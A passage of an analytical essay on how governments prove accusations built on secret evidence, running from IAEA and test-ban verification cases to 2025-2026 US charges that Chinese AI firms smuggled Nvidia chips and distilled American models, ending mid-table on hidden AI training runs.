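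No organisation can promise to keep the evidence it holds secure. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expect a few governments known for hacking to get into some of his organisation's computers. The system was still useful because it kept the information from nearly everyone else. That is less reassuring to a government accusing Russia or China, since the accused is one of the governments most able to break in.

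The main test case for the theory is the IAEA. For their 2019 article, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence governments had given the agency and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

Both changes fit the theory, but better protection may not have caused them. The agency began accepting intelligence from its members after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. That discovery gave governments a reason to share more intelligence, regardless of how well the agency protected it. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa were also abandoning their nuclear weapons work around then for their own reasons, which would have reduced the number of suspected facilities anyway.

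Secret disclosures are also hard to count, because researchers can include only those that somebody later revealed. If better security kept more of them secret, sharing grew by more than researchers can count. The IAEA's best-known cases show more clearly what confidential sharing can and cannot do.

### North Korea, Syria and Iran

In 1992, IAEA inspectors analysed samples from North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site. The results suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The inspectors asked to visit two places that might contain waste from the separation, but North Korea said they were military sites with no nuclear role. In February 1993, American satellite photographs were the main evidence presented at a closed session of the agency's board, which has 35 member governments. They appeared to show North Korea concealing a waste site.

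The board demanded access within a month. North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April 1993 the board voted by 28 to 2 to report it to the UN Security Council. So the closed session persuaded many governments outside the American alliances, which no accusation of secret nuclear testing has done. But the inspectors' own samples already pointed to undeclared plutonium, so the board did not have to rely on the photographs alone.

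In Syria's case, the IAEA got the evidence too late. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in September 2007, and the United States did not show the agency its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor until April 2008. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, complained about the delay. When inspectors reached the site in June, Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. The inspectors found particles of processed uranium, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor.

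American officials said they had kept quiet after the bombing because publicity might have provoked Syria to retaliate against Israel. Before the attack, a better confidentiality system might not have persuaded them to share their evidence, since an inspection would have warned Syria and made a surprise attack harder. Governments that can act alone may therefore withhold evidence even from an organisation they trust.

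In 2005, American officials showed the IAEA material that seemed to describe Iranian work on explosives, a missile warhead and uranium processing. Iran called the documents forgeries. The agency had to ask Iran to explain them, but the governments that supplied the material would not let it give Iran copies of much of it. Without copies, an innocent state may be unable to show what is wrong with a document, and a state that is lying can exploit the restriction.

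ElBaradei and some of his advisers doubted the documents, according to LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. The agency took them more seriously in 2008, when new information appeared to support them. In November 2011, under its next head, Yukiya Amano, the agency published an assessment based partly on the documents. LobeLog credits that assessment with persuading the European Union's members to adopt harsh sanctions and Asian states to comply with American ones. The incrimination benefit was therefore large, although most of the governments that acted had not seen the original evidence.

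LobeLog also raises the possibility that a hostile intelligence service fabricated some of the material, but offers no direct proof. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of work relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003. This conclusion supports the general allegation but does not show that every document was genuine.

### Who decides what the inspectors hear?

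One weakness of this arrangement, the analyst Mark Hibbs writes in *Intel Inside* (2012), is that a government may degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. Scrubbing can therefore be a problem even in a confidential channel, because a supplier that does not fully trust the IAEA removes the details that the agency's experts need.

Confidentiality systems also cannot stop a government from publishing its own evidence when it dislikes the pace of an investigation. In 2012 the Associated Press published a leaked graph, said to be Iranian, with calculations of a nuclear weapon's yield. It attributed the leak to officials from a country critical of Iran's programme, and Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably seen the document already. Such a leak can make the investigating organisation look like part of a campaign.

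Russia had already objected to the IAEA's growing use of intelligence. The agency called its approach "information-driven", and Russian diplomats began calling it "intelligence-driven" as a criticism. According to Hibbs, Moscow feared that bad information could give the United States and its allies a pretext for interfering in countries where Russia had interests. Iran's ambassador went further and told the agency's board that Western governments wanted inspectors to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries.

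Iran and Russia each had their own reasons to object. Iran was under investigation, and evidence that a former Soviet weapons scientist had worked there had embarrassed Russia. Their argument still has merit, because a government that supplies evidence also chooses which countries to report on. Carnegie and Carson accept this and compare such a government to somebody turning a tap on and off.

*Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reports that the United States has shared more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country. It links this to closer scrutiny of Iran than of American allies such as Pakistan. The comparison probably overstates the effect of intelligence. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the agency can inspect only the facilities Pakistan has agreed to open.

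An organisation can depend less on a single supplier of intelligence if it judges the material itself and is willing to reject it. In 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei contradicted it by concluding that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme was not genuine. His successor accepted the intelligence on Iran. If the agency had always agreed with the state that gave it the most intelligence, third states would have had less reason to believe it about Iran.

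Information can also flow the other way, from inspectors to intelligence agencies. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors from UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons while the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) states that the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. This gave some substance to Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spying.

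When the UN replaced UNSCOM in 1999, it made the new inspectors its own employees instead of borrowing staff from governments. That reduced the most obvious conflict of loyalty, but an inspector could still have worked for an intelligence service. An international inspectorate has to protect the accused state's secrets as well as the accuser's, because otherwise the accused state has good reason to refuse inspections.

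Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers sharing intelligence with international inspectors critical to arms control. National agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while inspectors have the legitimacy to visit a site and confirm or disprove the suspicion. However, the IAEA is the wrong organisation to handle a charge of nuclear testing, because its inspectors account for nuclear material and do not verify the test ban, which has its own procedure under the test-ban treaty.

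### Inspections under the test ban

Under the treaty's provisions on consultation and clarification, a government that suspects a test can ask the other state to explain what happened, and that state has 48 hours to answer (CTBTO, 2023). The treaty encourages governments to do this before requesting an inspection but does not require it, because the evidence may disappear while diplomats exchange letters.

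A government can base an inspection request on the International Monitoring System, its own national technical means, or both. Some negotiators had opposed the use of national means because, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE IV*, they feared that the states with the best satellites and sensors would use them in a discriminatory way. Russia later raised much the same objection at the IAEA.

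The compromise lets a state use technical information that it obtained consistently with international law. An intercepted signal might qualify, but a report from an informant in the weapons programme does not seem to. When China signed the treaty, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification, including the use of espionage or human intelligence. So if the American case about Lop Nur rests mainly on a human source, the United States might be unable to use its best evidence in a request.

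The request must also contain the data on which it is based, so an accuser can choose which data to rely on but cannot ask the Executive Council to act on a conclusion alone. The council's 51 member states, some of them probably close to the accused, would then decide. This procedure protects sources and methods less well than a private briefing to a few IAEA officials.

The council has 96 hours to decide, and Kimball notes that at least 30 members must approve. No country has a veto, but an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The treaty gives North America and Western Europe ten seats and Eastern Europe seven. Even if all seventeen voted in favour, which is unlikely because Russia belongs to the Eastern European group, the accuser would need thirteen more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East.

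The IAEA's vote on Syria shows how demanding this rule is. In June 2011, the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. That was enough because the IAEA counts only the votes for and against. The test-ban rule requires support from 30 of 51 members, or almost 59 percent, so support from 17 of 35 would have fallen short. The non-aligned states, which are reluctant to criticise China, could therefore block an inspection by abstaining.

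If the council approved, inspectors would reach the country within six days of the request. They would need to hurry because some of the best evidence decays. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that nuclear explosions produce, loses half its radioactivity about every five days. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock, loses half every 35 days. After 100 days, about one-seventh of the argon would remain, but less than one part in 500,000 of the xenon would.

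An inspection may cover no more than 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 km apart. The coordinates the CTBTO published for the two small seismic events of 22 June 2020 are almost 60 km apart, so a single inspection could not have covered both unless better analysis had placed them closer together. The inspected state may also shield equipment and buildings unrelated to the suspected test.

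None of this is available yet, because the council will exist only once the treaty enters into force. That still requires ratification by nine countries, including the United States and China, so neither the main accuser nor the accused can use the procedure. Ratification now would hardly help with the 2020 event because the gases have decayed, though inspectors who knew where to drill might still find longer-lived traces.

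Governments can cooperate voluntarily in the meantime. Kimball points to the treaty's article on settling disputes, under which the countries concerned should consult each other, and suggests that American and Russian experts could visit each other's test sites. The two countries went further in 1988.

### The joint experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974 but did not ratify it for years. American officials suspected the Soviets of exceeding its 150-kiloton limit. They estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant seismic recordings, but the two countries' test sites sit on different rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that analysts who ignored this difference in rock had overestimated Soviet yields and made false claims of cheating.

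A small error in magnitude can produce a large error in yield. As a rough example, suppose that magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and that the rock under the Soviet site transmits seismic waves so well that it adds 0.3 to the magnitude. An analyst who applies the Nevada scale will overestimate the yield by a factor of 10 to the power of 0.3/0.75, or about 2.5, and will mistake a legal test of 100 kilotons for an illegal one of 250.

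The United States wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests at the test site. It insisted on using a system called CORRTEX for all tests above 50 kilotons, according to a 1988 paper from the Federation of American Scientists. Technicians lower a cable into a hole near the nuclear device. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable, and electrical pulses sent along the cable show how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster.

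Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats resolve the dispute, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. They agreed that each country would explode a nuclear device at its own site while both sides measured the yield. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. A White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) says scientists and observers from both countries would attend each test and discuss the results.

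The second explosion followed at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September. That day the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and "nonintrusive", in a statement also held by the Reagan Library. The American government was promoting its preferred method, so its praise is not neutral. But seismologists could now compare their own estimates with a close-range measurement of a Soviet explosion.

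In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated the Semipalatinsk explosion at 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the measurements at the site. Their calibration curves came from earlier work, so the result was a fair test of them. It supported Sykes's previous view that the Soviet Union had been complying.

The seismic estimate still had a margin of error, which Sykes and Ekstrom put at a factor of 1.28 with 68 percent confidence, or a range of about 88 to 145 kilotons. Roughly 95 percent confidence requires doubling the margin on their logarithmic scale, which widens the range to about 69 to 185 kilotons. Seismic data alone therefore could not have proved that this explosion was below the limit, but they could show that a long series of tests did not fit a pattern of large violations.

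In 1990 the two countries agreed on new verification rules and brought the treaty into force. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says that the negotiations also changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance. The experiment was only partly responsible, since relations had improved greatly under Mikhail Gorbachev, and the Soviet Union might have refused such a visit a few years earlier.

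Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to reveal an informant or an intercepted message in 1988, because they disagreed about how to interpret seismic waves and both could collect new data on that. The charges against Russia and China are harder to test this way. The 1988 measurements were of large explosions that the two governments conducted openly, but under a zero-yield ban a country cannot legally set off even a small nuclear explosion for visitors to measure.

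China could allow a chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nur. Seismologists could then compare its signal at Makanchi with the one from 2020 to estimate how large the earlier event was and whether it came from the same place. This would narrow the dispute about the seismic record, but seismologists still could not tell whether the earlier event was nuclear, and the United States would have to prove the rest of its charge by other means.

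### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have begun to discuss more modest steps. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed in September that the two countries had held confidential talks. According to Williams (2026), in *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges*, these took place on the margins of international meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca. The Americans asked China to answer the charge that it had secretly conducted very small nuclear tests.

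On 6 October, CNN reported that the two governments were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear facilities. China first raised the idea, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), and the officials discussed American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. Atwood and Winkie describe the Trump administration as the side pushing for visits. Both accounts may be right, since Washington could have taken up a Chinese suggestion.

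In the talks, the United States was also willing to discuss reciprocal visits to test sites, according to a report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) in *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026). Sputnik adds that Trump and Xi did not take up the idea when they met in September, and that China still refused any discussion that might limit its nuclear build-up.

The discussions were informal and at an early stage. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) stresses in *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) that the two sides had not agreed to inspect each other, and notes that Reuters could not verify CNN's report. American officials planned to raise the matter again in the following months. No agreement on visits appears to have become public by early December 2026.

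A visit to a laboratory would reveal little about what happened in a tunnel in 2020. Even at Lop Nur, visitors would arrive more than six years after the event and see only the places that China chose to show them. Early visits may mainly help scientists get to know each other and work out what a useful measurement would require, as American and Soviet scientists did in Geneva in 1987.

Guancha presents China's idea as a way to build trust and contrasts it with the three-way arms control talks that Trump wants. It mentions that in March China took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to a retired nuclear plant in Chongqing. Such a plant probably holds few current secrets, so it is easier to open to visitors than an active test site would be, whether or not China has broken the test ban there.

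### Why an innocent state may refuse

Coe and Vaynman explain such refusals by a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a state is complying may also learn where its defences are weak, how good its other weapons are, or where to aim a missile. The inspected state then has to trust its rival not to exploit what they find.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. An arms control deal must make cheating a bad bet. Leaving out the lower value that states place on future gains, their condition is

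[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war, and the monitor could offer all of that value as a reward for compliance. G is what a successful cheater would gain, and k is the cost of trying.

If λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the right side of the condition is 7 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the monitor needs at least a 63 percent chance of catching an unfinished effort. If satellites and other national means give it only a 30 percent chance, it needs inspections or other cooperation from the state it is monitoring.

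But there is also an upper limit, because at some point inspections reveal so much that the monitor would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If that point is an 80 percent chance of detection, the two states can agree on any chance between 63 and 80 percent. If it is 50 percent, no level of inspection satisfies both, and even a state with no intention of cheating will refuse.

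Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The organisation that hid the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the concealment without learning about his security. They also wanted to search his palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work but were where he slept. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

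Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that the regime might be worried about its own safety, but this did not change the official view. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened up completely and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is probably too strong, because the United States was officially seeking a change of government in Iraq and went to war before UN inspectors, who had returned in November 2002, had finished their work.

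A state may also refuse inspections because they would reveal how weak it is. Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces between the world wars partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The head of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British officials feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany if it saw how low those stocks were.

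China could have similar worries about Lop Nur, where visitors might learn how reliable its warheads are or how far its scientists lag behind American ones, so refusing to let them into the tunnels is weak evidence of cheating. China's refusal to allow seismic stations near the site is somewhat more suspicious, because a seismometer would reveal much less than a visitor could learn in the laboratories, though it would still show when experiments took place.

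The model fits nuclear testing imperfectly. It assumes that everyone learns immediately when a secret effort succeeds, but a country that gained useful data from a tiny explosion could hide its success. It also assumes that the monitor never mistakes compliance for cheating, and faint signals like the one from June 2020 make such mistakes likely. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that expects punishment even when it complies has less reason to comply.

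A narrower measurement can sometimes satisfy both sides. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty, American officials first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories. The two countries settled on closer monitoring of fewer places. At one Soviet missile plant, American inspectors used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

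Something similar might work for nuclear experiments. In 2023 Jill Hruby, who then ran the NNSA, offered to develop arrangements under which countries could observe each other's subcritical experiments with radiation detectors. A chain reaction that sustains itself produces far more neutrons and gamma rays than one that dies out, so a detector in the tunnel could show which had occurred. The detector would have to be precise enough to distinguish the two but too crude to reveal how the device was built. Observers would also see only the experiments they were invited to, so a government could still cheat in another tunnel.

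## Have governments already made AI accusations without showing their evidence?

The nearest precedents are American charges since 2025 that Chinese companies obtained restricted chips or copied American models. As in the arms control cases, American officials made claims about hidden activity without explaining how they knew. But these are not accusations of breaking a treaty, since no treaty yet limits AI training as the CTBT limits nuclear tests. The chip charges concern US export law, and the copying charges mostly concern American companies' terms of use. China never agreed to follow either, so its government can respond without disputing the facts.

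### DeepSeek's chips, 2025

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the leading ones come from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's H100 chip to China. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, surprised the industry with models it said matched the best American ones. It said it had spent only $5.58 million on computing power, but AI experts suspected that the true cost was much higher.

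In June 2025 a senior State Department official claimed that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100 chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek aids China’s military and evaded export controls, US official says*. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls, and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. The official spoke anonymously, gave no details of the shell companies, and declined to say whether DeepSeek had evaded the controls.

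That last answer made the charge weaker than it had first sounded, much as General Ashley's answers about Russia did in 2019. "Access" to H100s could have been lawful, because American rules then let most Chinese companies remotely use restricted chips located in countries where Nvidia could sell them.

DeepSeek and two Chinese ministries did not respond to Reuters. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The H800 was a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. But three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s that it procured after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 claimed by the head of another AI company. Reuters could not verify the number.

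Some documentary evidence appeared in January 2026, when a House of Representatives committee obtained records from Nvidia. Nellis (2026) reports in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited the records to show that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), the records link the performance of DeepSeek's R1 model to software and hardware optimised together for the H800. This supports Nvidia's account of R1, and it carries some weight because Moolenaar was attacking the company. It does not rule out that DeepSeek also had H100s.

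### DeepSeek's chips, 2026

The next charge was about a newer chip, the Blackwell, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported, citing unnamed sources, that smugglers had got Blackwells to DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged method, in which data centres in countries that permitted the sale installed the chips and passed an inspection by server companies. Somebody then allegedly dismantled the machines and shipped them to China.

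On 23 February 2026 an unnamed senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were "likely" clustered at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official declined to say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. In the statement Reuters quoted, the Chinese embassy objected to "expansive use of export controls" but did not address the chips.

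The official had now specified a chip and a region, but those facts did little to help outsiders check the accusation. A satellite can photograph a data centre's roof and cooling equipment, but not the processors inside. The official also said the government expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. If outsiders then found no trace of Blackwells in the finished model, that would be consistent with the accusation. The claim that China had muffled its nuclear test in a cavity was hard to check for the same reason.

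Reuters described the official's statement as government confirmation of the smuggling story. The statement is separate confirmation only if the official and The Information's sources learned of the chips independently. Since all of them were anonymous, readers cannot tell whether they did.

The charge also came during a debate in Washington over whether to sell China the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks said that selling advanced chips would discourage Chinese companies from catching up. Two former national security officials promptly cited the DeepSeek claim as a reason not to sell. An anonymous official can influence such a debate at little personal risk, because nobody can hold that official responsible if the claim proves wrong.

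### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the top White House technology official, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model, released five days earlier, partly by distilling Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. *Distillation* means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger one. According to Chiacu's report for Reuters, Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had done this. He also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia GB300 chips. Chiacu reports no dates, number of queries or explanation of how the government got its information. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese embassy immediately replied.

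Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had "acquired" servers containing GB300s and had "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to Quartz (2026). Since late 2023, American rules had blocked sales of such chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the buyer wanted to put them, but renting time on somebody else's chips in Thailand was generally legal in July 2026. So an outsider who confirmed that Moonshot had trained a model in Thailand would still need to know who owned the servers before concluding that anyone had broken the rules.

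### Training on American models' answers

American companies have published more about distillation than their government has about chips. On 23 February, the day of the Blackwell charge, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) includes a count for each company and an outline of how Anthropic identified it:

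| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What pointed to the company |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Metadata that led to specific researchers |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1 percent of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's collection while it was still going on, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

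Anthropic said it had high confidence in these attributions and described the kinds of evidence behind them. The Defense Intelligence Agency did neither when it accused Russia in June 2019. Anthropic also wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it released a description of the evidence and withheld the logs, so readers can't check whether an account belonged to a Moonshot employee.

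Anthropic had a plausible reason to withhold the logs, since they would show distillers which mistakes to avoid and might expose other customers. It instead gave technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, much as governments share information confidentially with the IAEA. Some of those partners had seen the same behaviour on their own systems, so Anthropic's case did not rest only on its own data. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and it argued in the same post that its findings strengthened the case for chip export controls.

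OpenAI made similar complaints. In February it told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. After Kratsios's charge in July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled American models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI did not accuse Moonshot of wide-scale distillation until 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). It may have needed the time to investigate, or it may have preferred to let the government accuse Moonshot first.

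### The government adds its voice

The US government endorsed the companies' complaints in stages. In an April White House memo, described in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had accused, and wrote that the six had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The advisory also lists the American models each company targeted, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes.

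The three agencies may have relied heavily on what the companies told them, although having three agencies' names on a charge makes it look well supported. If an average exchange contained 300 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total about 5 billion tokens, enough on their own to match the agencies' description. An outsider who treated Anthropic's post and the advisory as independent findings could therefore be counting the same logs twice.

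The agencies' claim that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" needs different evidence, because a company's logs can show who sent a query but not what officials in Beijing knew. This part of the charge also matters most for relations between the two governments, since without it the dispute is between companies.

China rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called the charges groundless and threatened to respond if Washington acted against Chinese companies. But the spokesperson also defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use too. Chinese officials had made the same defence in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A US official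 said the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. China could hardly have defended a secret nuclear test as normal practice, so it had to deny having conducted one.

### What outsiders could verify

The best outside check on the distillation charges came from Chinese publications. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University said they chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used those to further train an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used two OpenAI models to generate training material.

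Anyone can confirm from the papers that Chinese developers, including one of the six accused companies, have trained models on the output of American models. The papers do not show that anyone used fraudulent accounts, or how much K3 benefited from Fable. They suggest that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. The Shanghai group considered about 5,000 well-chosen answers worth the effort, and even DeepSeek, with its small share of the Claude traffic, had thirty times that many exchanges.

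The government claims more broadly that copying explains China's progress. The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategies, and a US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed.

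K3 added to the doubts by ranking first on a leading coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of Fable itself. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the belief that Chinese open models advance simply by copying. The ranking is not decisive. A State Department cable had already argued in April that distilled models can match the originals on selected tests without equalling them overall. But if a weak result is taken to show that Moonshot depended on copying, and a strong one only that it copied well, the theory is hard to test from the model's results.

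### Jensen Huang's testimony

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had not previously acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were reaching China this way.

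Huang's admission is more credible because it went against Nvidia's interests. The company wants to sell more chips abroad, and evidence of smuggling strengthens the case for tighter controls. The admission makes the earlier American charges more plausible, but it does not establish that Blackwells reached DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia. It also may not be fully independent of other public claims, since Huang was answering questions after weeks of press reports about smuggling.

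Those reports centred on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes the evidence in an interview with Chris McGuire, one of the former officials who had cited the DeepSeek claim in February. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after ownership of Megaspeed passed to a new Singapore entity. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, with Alibaba as its main customer. In June 2025, the same month Nvidia rejected the charge about DeepSeek's H100s, it reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list.

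In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's CEO denied that he had believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. He also wrote that, as far as he believed, Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received and got no clear answer. Investigators can still try to answer that question using invoices, shipping records and visits to data centres. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia to preserve its documents. His opening statement, in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), relied on "troubling reports" of diversion and cited no intelligence finding.

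### Who acted on the charges?

American policy loosened despite the first charge against DeepSeek. In December 2025, six months after the State Department official spoke, President Trump decided to let Chinese companies buy H200s, though disputes over the conditions held up deliveries. Congress responded more quickly to the distillation charges. In April 2026 a House committee approved a bill to publish a list of foreign companies that copy American models and to authorise sanctions against them. In July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions could follow within weeks.

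The largest change came on 16 November 2026, when the administration required licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also barred Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they could not buy. These rules address the shell companies and remote access that the State Department official had described seventeen months earlier. But they came days after *The New York Times* published its findings about Megaspeed, and those findings may have done more to prompt the rules than any secret intelligence.

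Washington also sought support abroad. In its April cable, the State Department told American diplomats to raise the copying of American models with foreign governments, according to TechRadar. But the United States had less need to persuade other governments on chips than it does on nuclear testing, because it could tighten its own export rules without anyone's vote. The new licences will affect Southeast Asian governments whether or not they accept the accusations behind the rules.

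Two of those governments had already begun their own inquiries. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, in a case that local media linked to shipments of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. That June, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was investigating whether a Chinese company was using Nvidia servers there to train language models, and whether this broke Malaysian law. Both steps came before the State Department official's public charge, so neither could have been a response to it, though Washington may have passed on information privately. Singapore's prosecutors had to prove only fraud under Singapore law, not that DeepSeek had evaded American controls, and the defendants could challenge the evidence in court.

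## What would change if the accusation were a hidden AI training run?

No agreement between governments yet limits the size of AI training runs, so nobody has had to prove a breach of one. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a possible agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any run above a set amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would forbid runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. MIRI wants governments to halt development of AI that surpasses humans until it can be made safe.

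A *hidden training run* is one that a state conceals in breach of an agreed limit or reporting duty. China could treat the recent American charges about chips and copied models as disputes over US law and company terms. It could not treat an alleged breach of its own commitment that way, so the evidence would matter much more.

### What an accuser might hold

The adaptation times in this table are rough judgements, since no such case has occurred.

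| Evidence | What disclosure would expose | How fast the accused could adapt | Could others corroborate it? |
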